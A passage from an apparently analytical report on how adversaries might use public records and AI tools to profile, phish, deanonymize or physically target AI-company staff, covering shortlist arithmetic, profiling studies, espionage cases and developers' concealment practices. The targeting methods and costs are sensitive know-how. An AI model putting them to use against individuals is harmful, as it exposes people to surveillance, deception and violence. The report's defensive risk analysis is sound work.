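The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before the search, the odds that an employee is an access holder are 60 to 2,940, or 1 to 49. The sign is 16 times as common among access holders as among others (80% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 16 to 49, which is again a probability of about 25%.

Three out of four people on the shortlist still don't have access, and the shortlist misses 12 people who do. If the adversary picks five names at random from the shortlist, it has a 76% chance of including at least one access holder, compared with about 10% for five names from the whole company. The shortlist is very useful to a service that can make five friendly approaches without anyone reporting them, but less useful if the first person approached calls the security team.

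All the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Names on the shortlist | Access holders among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 195 | 48 | 25% |
| Sign appears for 10% of other staff | 342 | 48 | 14% |
| Sign appears for 1% of other staff | 77 | 48 | 62% |
| Only 15 access holders in the company | 161 | 12 | 7% |
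| A second, independent sign, shared by 50% of access holders and 10% of others | 39 | 24 | 62% |

The share of other staff with the sign matters so much because there are so many other staff. A vague sign, such as the word "engineering", might apply to most of the company and so be almost useless. A narrow one, such as the GPT-4 report's heading for people who watched over training runs, would leave far fewer wrong names. Concealment would lower the other number, the 80%.

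Aggregation is powerful, but the second sign in the last row raises the share to 62% only if it is independent of the first. This means that among people with the same level of access, having one sign makes the other no more likely. People tend to overrate aggregation because public records about the same person are rarely independent. A researcher who calls herself an infrastructure engineer in her profile will probably do so on her website too, and the second statement adds almost nothing to the first. If every person with one sign also has the other, the share stays at 25% however many sources the adversary collects.

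The example also assumes that the adversary links every sign to the right person. If the adversary attaches one sign in five to the wrong person, about 39 of the 48 access holders stay on the shortlist and the share drops to about 20%. It also assumes that the adversary can find everyone who has the sign and that nobody's access has changed since the sign appeared.

Nobody has published these rates for a real AI developer. An outsider would need to know who has access to measure them. A developer does know, so it could count how many people with access carry a public sign and how many other employees do.

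### Why job changes matter

An author list from March shows who had worked on a model by then. In November, some of them have left, others have moved to teams with different permissions, and new people have taken over their accounts. Adversaries can use job announcements to tell which older records are still accurate.

Suppose a quarter of the people on the invented company's shortlist have left since the signs appeared, with access holders leaving at the same rate as everyone else. The shortlist still has 195 names, but only 36 of them (18%) are current access holders. An adversary who sees the departures can cross off 49 names, which leaves 36 access holders among 146 people and brings the share back to 25%. The adversary still doesn't know who replaced the 12 access holders who left, unless the replacements have announced their new jobs.

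An announcement also solves part of the linkage problem, because someone who writes that they are leaving one company for another shows that the records from both companies belong to one person.

A reader can learn about staff changes at DeepSeek by comparing the name lists in two reports published a few months apart. The V4 report has about 270 names under "Research & Engineering", and the V4.1-Flash report has about 465, so at least 200 names are new to that heading. V4 marks ten people as departed, and all ten are gone from the later list. V4.1-Flash marks nine people as departed, seven of whom were on the V4 list without a mark. The other two do not appear in V4, so they may have joined and left between the reports.

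At least ten more names disappear without any mark. Some of these people may have left, and others may still be listed under a different form of their name, since DeepSeek switches between initials and full names. Comparing two lists also dates a move only to within several months, whereas a social media post usually dates it to within days.

Journalists read the V4 list in the same way. DeepSeek released the report in April 2026, before it appeared on arXiv in June. By 28 April, TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) had reported the ten marked names. It also cited a Chinese newspaper, which reported that at least five core researchers had left since the second half of 2025 and listed their areas of work, including base models and reasoning. Readers could then tell what kinds of knowledge the departing researchers had, which the asterisks alone did not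 show.

Newcomers interest an adversary because they are easier to deceive. Someone in their first weeks has met few colleagues, doesn't know what a normal request from the IT department looks like, and expects messages about accounts and equipment. But they may not have much access yet, because a careful employer grants it gradually. The best time to deceive them may be a little later, when they have more access but still don't know their colleagues well. A dated announcement of the new job lets an adversary estimate when that is.

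Researchers who have left an employer no longer have access but still know what they learned there, and an offer of paid consulting work from a stranger will not seem odd to them. The riskiest time for the employer is probably just before they leave, when they still have access and may already feel loyal to someone else. Public records rarely cover those weeks, because most people announce a move only after they have resigned. An adversary who wants to reach them before they leave needs another source, such as a colleague who has heard that they are unhappy.

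## How much of this profiling can AI now do?

Listing an AI developer's staff, linking their records and guessing their roles used to take hours, so an adversary had to decide early whom to research. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now do much of this work for less than a dollar a person. There is good evidence that they can find and summarise public information about someone, but much less evidence that such profiles lead to successful attacks. Most of that evidence comes from students, office workers and cybersecurity staff, not from employees of AI developers.

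### Profiles and phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a system that searched the public web for a person, wrote a profile of them and sent them a phishing email, a message meant to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving up a password. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing.

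The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% the system found the right person but little about them, and in 4% it described somebody else. It wrote at most 51 profiles, so the 4% represents one or two people. Participants had supplied their affiliation and field, which made it easier to find the right person, but an adversary can get much the same information from an author list.

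Heiding and colleagues randomly split the participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an adapted spam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a human could correct. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 73%. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, offering research jobs to students of any subject, while the AI system wrote a different email for each person. Tailoring therefore brought no measurable gain in clicks over one good general email, but the AI system saved labour. The team needed about 34 minutes to research and write to one target by hand, and the system did it for about four cents.

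Other work suggests that personal details help phishing a little if they are right. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 US workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail, from the name of their workplace up to a real colleague and a shared project. The odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% per level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But the emails' score for convincingness rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level, and wrong or vague details made readers suspicious. Participants also knew that every email was fake, so their answers may not match what they would do at work and are a poor guide to it. For AI researchers, the highest level of detail is often public, since a technical report names both the project and the colleagues.

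### The Social-HUMINT study

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) measures the profiles themselves in the most detail. It lists 38 capabilities that intelligence staff use to study and approach individuals, from planning and passive observation to conversation with the target. A panel of 13 cybersecurity professionals reviewed the list, and 31 of the 38 passed the usual threshold for relevance. The AI system that Casoria and Romano then built performs only some of this human work, mainly collecting public data, extracting facts, inferring what the target has not stated, and predicting which approach the target would prefer.

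Researchers tested an AI profiling system on 14 cybersecurity professionals from their own network, who all agreed to take part and had active public profiles on LinkedIn and Facebook. The system wrote a report on each participant, and the participants then marked the mistakes in their own reports.

It extracted 711 correct facts and 15 wrong ones, and participants named 25 that it had missed. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, which here is 711 of 726, or 97.9%. Recall is the share of the things it should have found that it did find, which is 711 of 736, or 96.6%. F1 combines the two in a kind of average that is low if either of them is low:

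F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.973, or 97.3%

An older, standard program for picking out names, places and dates found 536 of the 736 facts but also returned 4,930 wrong items. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed facts and wrong items, was therefore only 17.3%.

The 97.3% recall is probably a little too high, because a fact that both the system and the participant overlook is never counted as missed. Casoria and Romano say that the true recall may be higher than they measured, because participants may not remember everything they have made public. The score also measures how well the system reads a profile, with no separate figure for how often it picks the right person among several with the same name, which was the main difficulty in the study of DeepSeek's authors.

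Participants gave the system's inferences an average rating of 4.73 on a scale from 0 to 5. The inferences covered skills, interests, career direction, caution about privacy, topics that might start a conversation, and the person's level of access inside their organisation. Level of access, which is what a spy most wants to know, scored 4.57, and nobody rated it below 3.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the extraction score. People readily accept general and flattering descriptions of themselves, and no participant rated a stranger's profile for comparison. No one checked the inferred access against an employer's records either. A system could do well by guessing that a cybersecurity professional has more access than most people.

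For the last test, each participant answered 12 questions about job approaches, communication style and personal interests by ranking four options that the system had drawn from their profile. The system predicted each ranking and got the first choice right 52% of the time, against 25% by chance. Its average Kendall's tau was 0.36 (−1 is a reversed order and 1 an identical one), which means it put about 68% of the pairs of options in the participant's order, against 50% by chance. It did best on communication style (0.54) and worst on interests (0.23). The only comparison was with random guessing, so part of this accuracy may come from preferences that most people in the profession share.

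Casoria and Romano's study supports only the conclusion that public posts contain enough information to help an attacker choose between approaches. They sent no messages, so they did not test whether anyone would be deceived. Someone asked to rank four approaches has to put one first, even if they would ignore all four in real life. For an attack to succeed, the target would also have to receive the message, believe it and do something harmful, and the employer's security controls would then have to fail.

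A profile cost between 14 and 18 cents in fees to the AI provider and took about eight and a half minutes.

### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Deanonymization means identifying the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account. Professional records contain little about why someone might cooperate with a spy, but a pseudonymous account may show that they are in debt or angry with their employer.

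Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 987 LinkedIn profiles and had language models look for each person's account among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The system linked about 445 people correctly and four or five wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. This is a precision of 99% and a recall of 45.1%, though Cimpanu (2026), in *LLMs can deanonymize internet users based on their past comments*, reported only the precision. An older statistical method reached a recall of only 0.1% at the same precision.

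The test accounts were easier to identify than most. All 987 people had linked to their LinkedIn profile in their Hacker News biography. The links let the researchers check the answers without exposing anybody, and they were removed before the test along with names and other direct identifiers. But people who advertise their identity have little reason to be careful about what else they write, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their recall too high. In a harder test, they split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match them. Recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%.

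Everyone in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account, but not everyone at a company would. The table shows how the results per 1,000 employees would change if fewer of them had one. It uses the measured rates for people with an account and assumes, purely for illustration, that the system wrongly names an account for 1% of people without one.

| Employees with an account | Correct links | Wrong links | Precision |
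|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 451 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 10% | 45.1 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 9.9 | 31% |

An adversary can demand more confidence and accept fewer matches. In another Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. I would treat that estimate with caution because it depends on the system wrongly matching no more than about one in a million people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people.

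Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself, descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, with direct identifiers removed from the text. It identified 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. In a more realistic trial, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their research in anonymous interviews published by Anthropic. The researchers judged that it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, though no scientist confirmed this.

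The newest test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), invented 822 interviews using public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so guesses could be checked against known identities. The best of 15 model set-ups identified 48% of these people. Across all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection, only 43 matches (3.4%) could be verified. The true number may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees are. The people behind the invented interviews all had public web pages, which makes them easier to find. Many AI researchers have such pages too, so they are probably more exposed than Anthropic's average interviewee.

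Two of the five best set-ups in that test used models whose weights anyone can download, so an AI company's rules about misuse would not stop a determined user. Hiding names in the transcripts also gave little protection, since at least one model could still identify 85% of a sample that had been identifiable before.

A model can sometimes recognise a writer without searching. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified her as the author of her unpublished drafts. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), 150 words were enough each time, but the model failed to identify people who had published nothing under their own names. A researcher with a popular blog therefore has more reason to worry about this than an engineer who has never written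 one.

Success also depends heavily on whether the searcher already has a list of suspects. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an agent list 20 possible authors for a news article. The list included the true author 1.2% of the time when the agent started from an open web search, and 78.1% of the time when it had a prepared database of journalists and their writing. An adversary interested in one AI developer can prepare such a database from the company's author lists and its researchers' websites.

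### Authors of anonymous papers and reviews

Identifying who wrote an anonymous paper under peer review is a similar task. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. The best model picked the right author 42% of the time, while 20 human researchers managed 11%. The gap looks large partly because the humans did worse than random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time.

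The model seems to rely heavily on matching topics. When the wrong candidates came from a source where subjects were more closely matched, its shortlists averaged 2.78 of the five names and included the true author about 51% of the time, compared with about 56% for random shortlists of that size. This suggests that an abstract alone would rarely show which member of a specialised team wrote an unsigned paper, though it may well point to the team.

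*ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) tested whether AI could match peer reviews, with the names removed, to papers the reviewers had submitted. The reviews came from a publisher that prints reviewers' names, so the matches could be checked. For each review, the system chose among a median of 414 papers on related subjects. It compared subject knowledge and writing style, including in the authors' replies to their own reviewers. It ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of the reviews, or 56.4% with a stronger model, compared with 0.5% by chance.

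The sample was 298 reviews, none from an AI conference, and every reviewer had a paper in the pool. A correct match leads only to a paper, which may have many authors. Still, the method uses documents that many conferences publish on purpose, whereas it took a software fault to expose ICLR's reviewers in 2025.

### What cheap profiling changes

Profiles of 3,000 employees would cost about $480 at 16 cents each. The same job would take one person about 29 working weeks, based on the time Heiding and colleagues needed for research alone. An adversary who can afford to profile everyone no longer has to start with famous researchers or guess which names are worth the effort.

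AI weakens the protection that a long, plain author list offers. Google's Gemini author list gives 3,295 names without roles, but a program can look them all up for about $530 and pick out the people whose own profiles mention infrastructure. It can repeat the search each month to catch people who have changed jobs. The program can find only public information, so an administrator who signs no papers and keeps no public profile is as hard to find as before.

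Intelligence services could already pay people to do this work, so the biggest change is probably for criminals and lone individuals. They could buy phone location records, which can show where someone sleeps and so matter more to a stalker than any job title. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), an AI system identified the people behind simulated location records in 72% of the cases where a clear answer was possible, at $2.24 and 17 minutes per attempt. The test was small and covered only Switzerland.

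Pseudonyms now protect people less, especially those who post often and mention their work. They still keep a casual reader from identifying the writer, and a model has little to compare if someone has written little under either their real name or their pseudonym.

### Errors, platform limits and defence

Producing more profiles also produces more mistakes. If the 4% rate of wrong identifications held for 3,000 employees, 120 profiles would describe the wrong person. A spy can tolerate those errors, but they could be serious for the people misidentified, since a violent person might act on a false match.

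Researchers also know little about how often such systems invent facts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found only one open-source intelligence system whose rate of invented facts had been measured from start to finish. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions. In the Social-HUMINT study, 29% of participants complained of incorrect data despite the high overall score.

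Social media platforms make it harder to collect profiles in bulk. LinkedIn shows less of a profile to people outside its owner's network, and the large platforms limit requests, look for automated behaviour and ban accounts that copy pages. However, Casoria and Romano note that US courts have repeatedly found that copying public pages without logging in does not breach a platform's terms. In TrendAI's *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, a security company profiled a firm's leadership in under half an hour despite LinkedIn's protections, though it did not measure accuracy. Platform limits probably matter more when collecting thousands of profiles than a few dozen, but the published tests are too small to show how much more.

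Defenders can use the same models. An employer can profile its own staff, with their consent, to see what an outsider would learn. Writers can have a model disguise their text, but the rewriting damages it somewhat. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), human judges found something false in 13% of the passages the proposed system rewrote, and the system has no formal guarantee of privacy.

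Models can also screen incoming email. In the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show whether such a filter would be usable at work. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, and staff who saw that many false warnings would soon stop reading the warnings.

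## What have adversaries done with information about staff?

Documented cases in which an outsider used information about an AI developer's staff against them are rare. Most of the well-described cases happened in related fields, at a defence software company, in policy research and in government. The cases also differ in how well they have been proved. A guilty plea or a jury's verdict is a legal finding. An indictment means that a grand jury, which usually hears only from prosecutors, thought there was enough evidence to bring charges. A security company's report on a hacking group is expert opinion that no court has examined.

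### Following and intimidation

The most detailed recent case is the US prosecution of Igor D'iu, a Russian national arrested on 30 October 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026), published on 18 November, a grand jury charged him with conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the Attorney General, interstate stalking, and fraud involving identity documents. The officials quoted there describe the conduct as alleged. D'iu was due back in court on 24 November.

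Prosecutors allege that a Russian man watched employees of a large, publicly traded technology and defence business whose software Ukraine uses against Russia, Martin (2026) reports in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*. They do not name the company, but Bloomberg identified it as Palantir, which did not respond to Martin. Palantir is a defence software firm, not an AI developer, and the alleged motive was its help to Ukraine.

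According to Martin, D'iu's handlers gave him "target packages" on employees, including one executive. Each covered the person's relatives, career history and home address and assessed their "strengths and weaknesses". FBI agents found such assessments for at least three employees, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026). They also found a notebook with ten handwritten addresses, many of them employees' homes.

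Sources differ on who did the research. Martin writes that the handlers supplied the profiles, while *Russian National Indicted for Stalking Silicon Valley Defense Tech Workers* (Focal News, 2026) reports an allegation that D'iu compiled dossiers himself. Both could be true. In the *Criminal Complaint* (Wong, 2026), an FBI agent swears that D'iu received tasks and resources "to research and stalk" employees. Miller reports in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* that investigators also found Google searches for employees' home addresses, including a senior executive's, in accounts under D'iu's own name.

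None of these press accounts gives a source for the information in the packages. Professional profiles contain career histories, and American data brokers sell home addresses and the names of relatives. But an intelligence service could also have stolen the details or got them from somebody inside the company. The assessment of weaknesses required someone's judgement, perhaps based on public posts or on something more private.

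Much of D'iu's alleged work was collecting information that his handlers could not get from a distance. They told him to pose as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to check who lived there. Investigators say all four addresses in the messages they found belonged to employees, so the handlers wanted someone to confirm data that was already accurate. D'iu photographed laptop screens at two cafés near the company's Palo Alto office. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, to collect data from any employees in range. Martin notes that the filings do not show whether this yielded anything.

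Wong compares the case with an earlier one in which a man travelled to Miami in 2020 for someone he believed to be a Russian official. His task was to get the number plate and parking location of one person's car, which also had to be done in person.

Such work is expensive. D'iu received three cash payments of $15,000, according to the affidavit, whereas an AI system can now profile a person for well under a dollar. Even if everything in the packages came from public records, hiding those records would have removed one of the cheapest parts of the operation.

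The pursuit that exposed D'iu took place on 3 September 2026, when prosecutors say he followed a female employee nearly 30 miles from the Palo Alto office towards San Francisco. She took back roads and turned into a grocery store's car park to shake him off, but he stayed behind her, running a red light and making illegal turns. She called 911, and he gave up once she had reached a police officer. The police report describes her as emotionally distressed. D'iu told the police he had wanted to ask her on a date.

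This is the clearest harm in the case, but it may not have required a name, because a person waiting outside an office can follow whoever drives out. No account links the woman to a target package. The company's security cameras had recorded D'iu's rented car outside the office in the days before, and the footage may show two other attempts to follow employees.

The handlers' purpose is also uncertain. The prosecutors describe an attempt to harass and intimidate, and the stalking charge requires that kind of intent, since watching someone is not enough. But the packages also contained information about people's weaknesses, which isn't needed to follow their cars and would be more useful for recruiting or blackmailing them.

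The link to the Russian state is also an allegation. An FBI official says that the Russian government "allegedly recruited, directed, and funded" D'iu. The indictment, as quoted by Focal News, describes his contacts on the messaging service Telegram more loosely as "associated with and/or located within Russia". D'iu told investigators that his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland", but this doesn't establish who they were.

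### Impersonation

Adversaries can also use a researcher's name without approaching the researcher. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the email security company Proofpoint, describes a group that posed as prominent economists and AI experts to steal passwords. Proofpoint calls the group TA419 and believes it works in China's interest.

*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNN report that in February 2026 the hackers emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. In the subject line, they asked for feedback on the military use of Anthropic's Claude. From July, they posed as Lynne Parker, who had held a senior technology post at the White House, and as an economist who used to work at the State Department. In those emails, they invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or to help with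 a Senate report on export controls.

The hackers' first message only proposed a collaboration. Later messages carried malicious files or linked to a page for entering a password. Mascellino (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that the hackers wanted the experts' Microsoft 365 accounts. Such an account typically holds years of email, including drafts and private advice to officials.

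Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, at a handful of organisations, and did not name them. Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a university research centre. Engler said the email in Parker's name "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field and learned it was fake. Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message. Neither Reuters nor Stan reports that anyone lost an account, though a victim who never noticed would not appear in their articles.

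Public information helped the hackers find experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Think tanks advertise these specialties because they want officials and journalists to consult their staff. The information also gave the hackers people to impersonate. In a 2025 report on TA415, another China-aligned group, Proofpoint describes emails sent in the name of John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China. Proofpoint says state-aligned hackers often pose as prominent people to exploit "the trust and credibility tied to their public profiles".

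Impersonation works best when the recipient has heard of the person or can quickly confirm that they exist. Outside the company, a senior employee who deals with policy is therefore much more useful to impersonate than an unknown engineer with access to model weights. Hiding the engineer's name would not have stopped these emails. Greater secrecy might even make some impersonations easier, because an outsider who receives a message from an unfamiliar "Anthropic researcher" would have no staff page or author list to check. Engler caught the impostor because Parker was well known and he could ask people who knew her field.

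The attribution to China rests on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, because other governments also want to know what the US government plans to do about AI. China denies hacking of this kind. Proofpoint thinks the targets suggest an interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone", so the group may have wanted both.

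### Choosing whom to phish

In May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten people, all connected with one leading US AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). The hackers wrote from a free email account, posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool, and attached a file that supposedly explained the problem. Proofpoint, which discovered the campaign, did not name the organisation.

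OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a suspected Chinese group had sent its employees the same sort of message. It said its filters had stopped the emails before they reached staff's corporate accounts.

The small number of recipients suggests that the hackers chose them deliberately, since a group that wanted any employee would have written to more people. Axios does not report how they chose. They could have used a contributor list, but also a stolen address book or a list of conference participants. The message required little research, because almost anyone at an AI company might hear from a user with a problem.

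### False headhunters

An adversary who poses as a recruiter has an ordinary reason to ask strangers about their work. Officials have warned about this for years, mainly to protect governments. In October 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned current and former federal employees about foreign intelligence services that posed as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. In November 2025 MI5 told members of Parliament that Chinese intelligence was using recruiters' profiles on LinkedIn to contact large numbers of people. MI5 listed parliamentary staff, economists and think tank employees among the targets. China called the allegation a fabrication.

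The 20,000 is a count of approaches, most of which probably came to nothing. MI5 did not say how it arrived at the number, how many of the people approached worked on AI, or how many replied. Comparing it with MI5's 2021 figure of 10,000 to find a trend would be misleading, because the earlier figure covered several hostile states over five years.

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence, and received a 14-month prison sentence. He admitted to finding Americans through LinkedIn, where he checked the suggested contacts almost every day. His handlers told him to find out whether people were unhappy at work or short of money. At least three Americans with sensitive jobs gave him information or wrote reports for him.

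Yeo's case is among the best evidence that public profiles help a spy select people, because he described the process himself and a court accepted his plea. But he also advertised jobs at a fake consulting company he had set up, and received more than 400 résumés, about 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. A résumé sent in confidence usually contains more than a public profile, and the applicant has already shown an interest in new work. Even if an AI developer removed every staff name from the web, its employees might still answer such an advert.

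In 2017, a man who claimed to be a headhunter contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, on LinkedIn. Mallory was in debt, and he later sold secrets to Chinese intelligence for $25,000. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2019. His profile let the man reach him, but he probably cooperated because of his debts.

The best-proven theft from an AI developer did not involve such a search for a source. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the computing systems Google uses to train its models. According to the indictment, he began copying files in May 2022, and the head of a Chinese start-up emailed him about a senior job that June. Public information may explain how the start-up found him, but not the theft, which had already begun.

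### Violence

In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was reportedly injured. According to the police, the suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Investigators reportedly found a list naming other people in the AI industry.

No change to author lists or staff pages would have concealed Altman or the headquarters. The list is more relevant to other employees, but its importance depends on who was on it. Anyone can write down the names of chief executives and well-known investors from memory or news reports. A list that included ordinary researchers would be much stronger evidence that signing papers exposes people to violence.

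Threats have also reached people who are not executives. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a reported threat against its employees. But the best-known figure for 2026, a sevenfold rise in threats, covers only AI executives. The rise may partly reflect closer monitoring, because companies that hire more guards and analysts will find more threats.

Someone who blames a whole company can go to its office without knowing any names. Names matter more if the person wants to find somebody at home. A technical report does not contain home addresses, so the name is a starting point for finding one, as it may have been in D'iu's alleged searches.

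### How much did public names matter?

The last column of the table compares what happened with what would have happened if the organisation had kept its staff's names out of public view. Nobody can observe the alternative, so the comparison is a judgement.

| Case | Strength of the evidence | Would hiding staff names have hindered the adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Target packages on Palantir staff | Indictment, reported contents | Possibly, if the research started from public profiles |
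| Pursuit of a Palantir employee | Indictment, with a police report and camera footage | Probably not, since waiting outside the office was enough |
| Emails in the names of AI experts | A security company's analysis, and one target who confirmed an email | Hardly, because the experts and the people impersonated had public roles |
| Phishing at a US AI organisation, 2024 | A security company's analysis | Possibly, but how the hackers chose the recipients is unknown |
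| Yeo's recruitment of Americans | Guilty plea | Partly, though many people sent him their résumés |
| Theft by a Google engineer | Jury verdict | No, because he already had access |
| Attack on Altman's home | Police account | No |

Yeo's case shows that spies select people from professional profiles, and the D'iu case, if prosecutors prove it, shows that they assemble career histories into files on individuals. It is reasonable to apply this to AI researchers, because they publish the same kinds of information and hold secrets that states want. But this is an inference from other professions, as none of the cases shows that an adversary used a paper's author list or contribution statement to find someone with access to an AI developer's secrets.

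Investigators also have little reason to establish where an adversary's information came from. To convict someone of acting as a foreign agent, prosecutors must show that a foreign government or official directed the defendant. It makes no legal difference whether the agent found a victim's name on LinkedIn or in a stolen file. Court records may therefore omit the source even if investigators know it.

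The known cases are also a skewed sample, because most of them became public when something went wrong for the adversary. D'iu allegedly followed a woman so conspicuously that she called the police, and he searched for addresses in accounts under his own name. Engler thought an email looked odd. A more careful service could choose one engineer from a developer's papers and arrange a friendly introduction that nobody reports. Public records would be most valuable in this kind of operation, so the known cases may understate the importance of such records.

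Other biases work in the opposite direction. Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email and sees attacks that arrive by email. MI5 publishes warnings partly to make people cautious. LinkedIn messages leave a record that investigators can recover, but an introduction through a former colleague may not, so the role of professional networking sites may look larger than it is.

A developer could collect better evidence than outsiders have. When an employee reports a suspicious approach, the security team can ask what the stranger already knew and check which of those details were public at the time. The developer could also check whether employees publicly linked to sensitive work report approaches more often than colleagues in similar jobs who aren't. The reports would still leave out approaches that employees mistook for genuine job offers or new friendships.

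## What have developers done to hide staff, and has it worked?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has made the best-documented attempt by an AI developer to keep its ordinary employees out of public view. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two partners in June 2024. OpenAI's best-known instruction for hiding staff applied during a single emergency. Most public information about security at other developers concerns buildings, computers and hiring.

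### Staying off LinkedIn

In early 2025 SSI had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles, according to Israel Hayom's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article based on unnamed people who knew the company. Employees seem to have complied, since the Israeli technology news site CTech found almost no trace of the company on LinkedIn (*Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B and doesn’t want you to know*). SSI's Tel Aviv office had no sign, and many staff worked from home. Job candidates interviewing in person had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks phone and Wi-Fi signals.

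None of these accounts gives SSI's reason for the LinkedIn practice, but the most likely one is product secrecy. Sutskever had told associates that he was not using OpenAI's methods and had found a "different mountain to climb", and other investors and researchers badly wanted to know what it was. A staff list would have given them a clue, because if a company with 20 employees hires five specialists in the same technique, a rival can guess what it is trying. *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* (2025), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, treats the silence as normal for a start-up that has not yet announced a product.

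Fear of poaching is also a plausible motive, because losing two or three people would matter to a company that small. Fear of spies or of indiscreet candidates would explain the Faraday cage. None of the reports connects the practice with physical safety.

The accounts of SSI's LinkedIn practice date from 2025, and the practice may have changed as the company grew. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI had hired more than 50 people and that its operations were still a mystery.

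### Taking off the badge

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a protest group. According to WIRED, a member of OpenAI's communications team wrote on the company's internal Slack that the man "has expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Staff received three pictures of him. The company told them to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo.

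Stop AI said it had expelled the man that week after he assaulted another member, and had warned the police and the large AI companies. He then disappeared. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff on the day that there was no sign of "active threat activity", but police were still looking for him in early December, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

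Removing a badge takes a second and doesn't hinder research. It makes an employee harder to pick out in a crowd, which helps against someone who would attack anybody from OpenAI. It helps less near the office door, where someone can watch who comes out, and this man had reportedly been to OpenAI's premises before. There is no public report that he attacked anyone, but that isn't evidence that the advice to remove badges worked, because nobody has established that he came looking for employees that day.

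The advice would not have helped against the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, which happened at about 3:40 a.m., according to The Next Web's *Police arrest 20-year-old after Molotov cocktail thrown* (2026). After the attack, OpenAI asked staff not to let anyone follow them into the building.

### What is known about other developers

It is unclear whether any other leading developer tells ordinary staff to hide their employer. Reporting from 2026 on security at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describes turnstiles, restricted buildings and counterintelligence teams, but doesn't mention such a rule. There is no well-known example at Google DeepMind, xAI or the Chinese developers either. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that no rule exists, because a company would probably put one in a staff handbook or security briefing, where outsiders would learn of it only through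 a leak.

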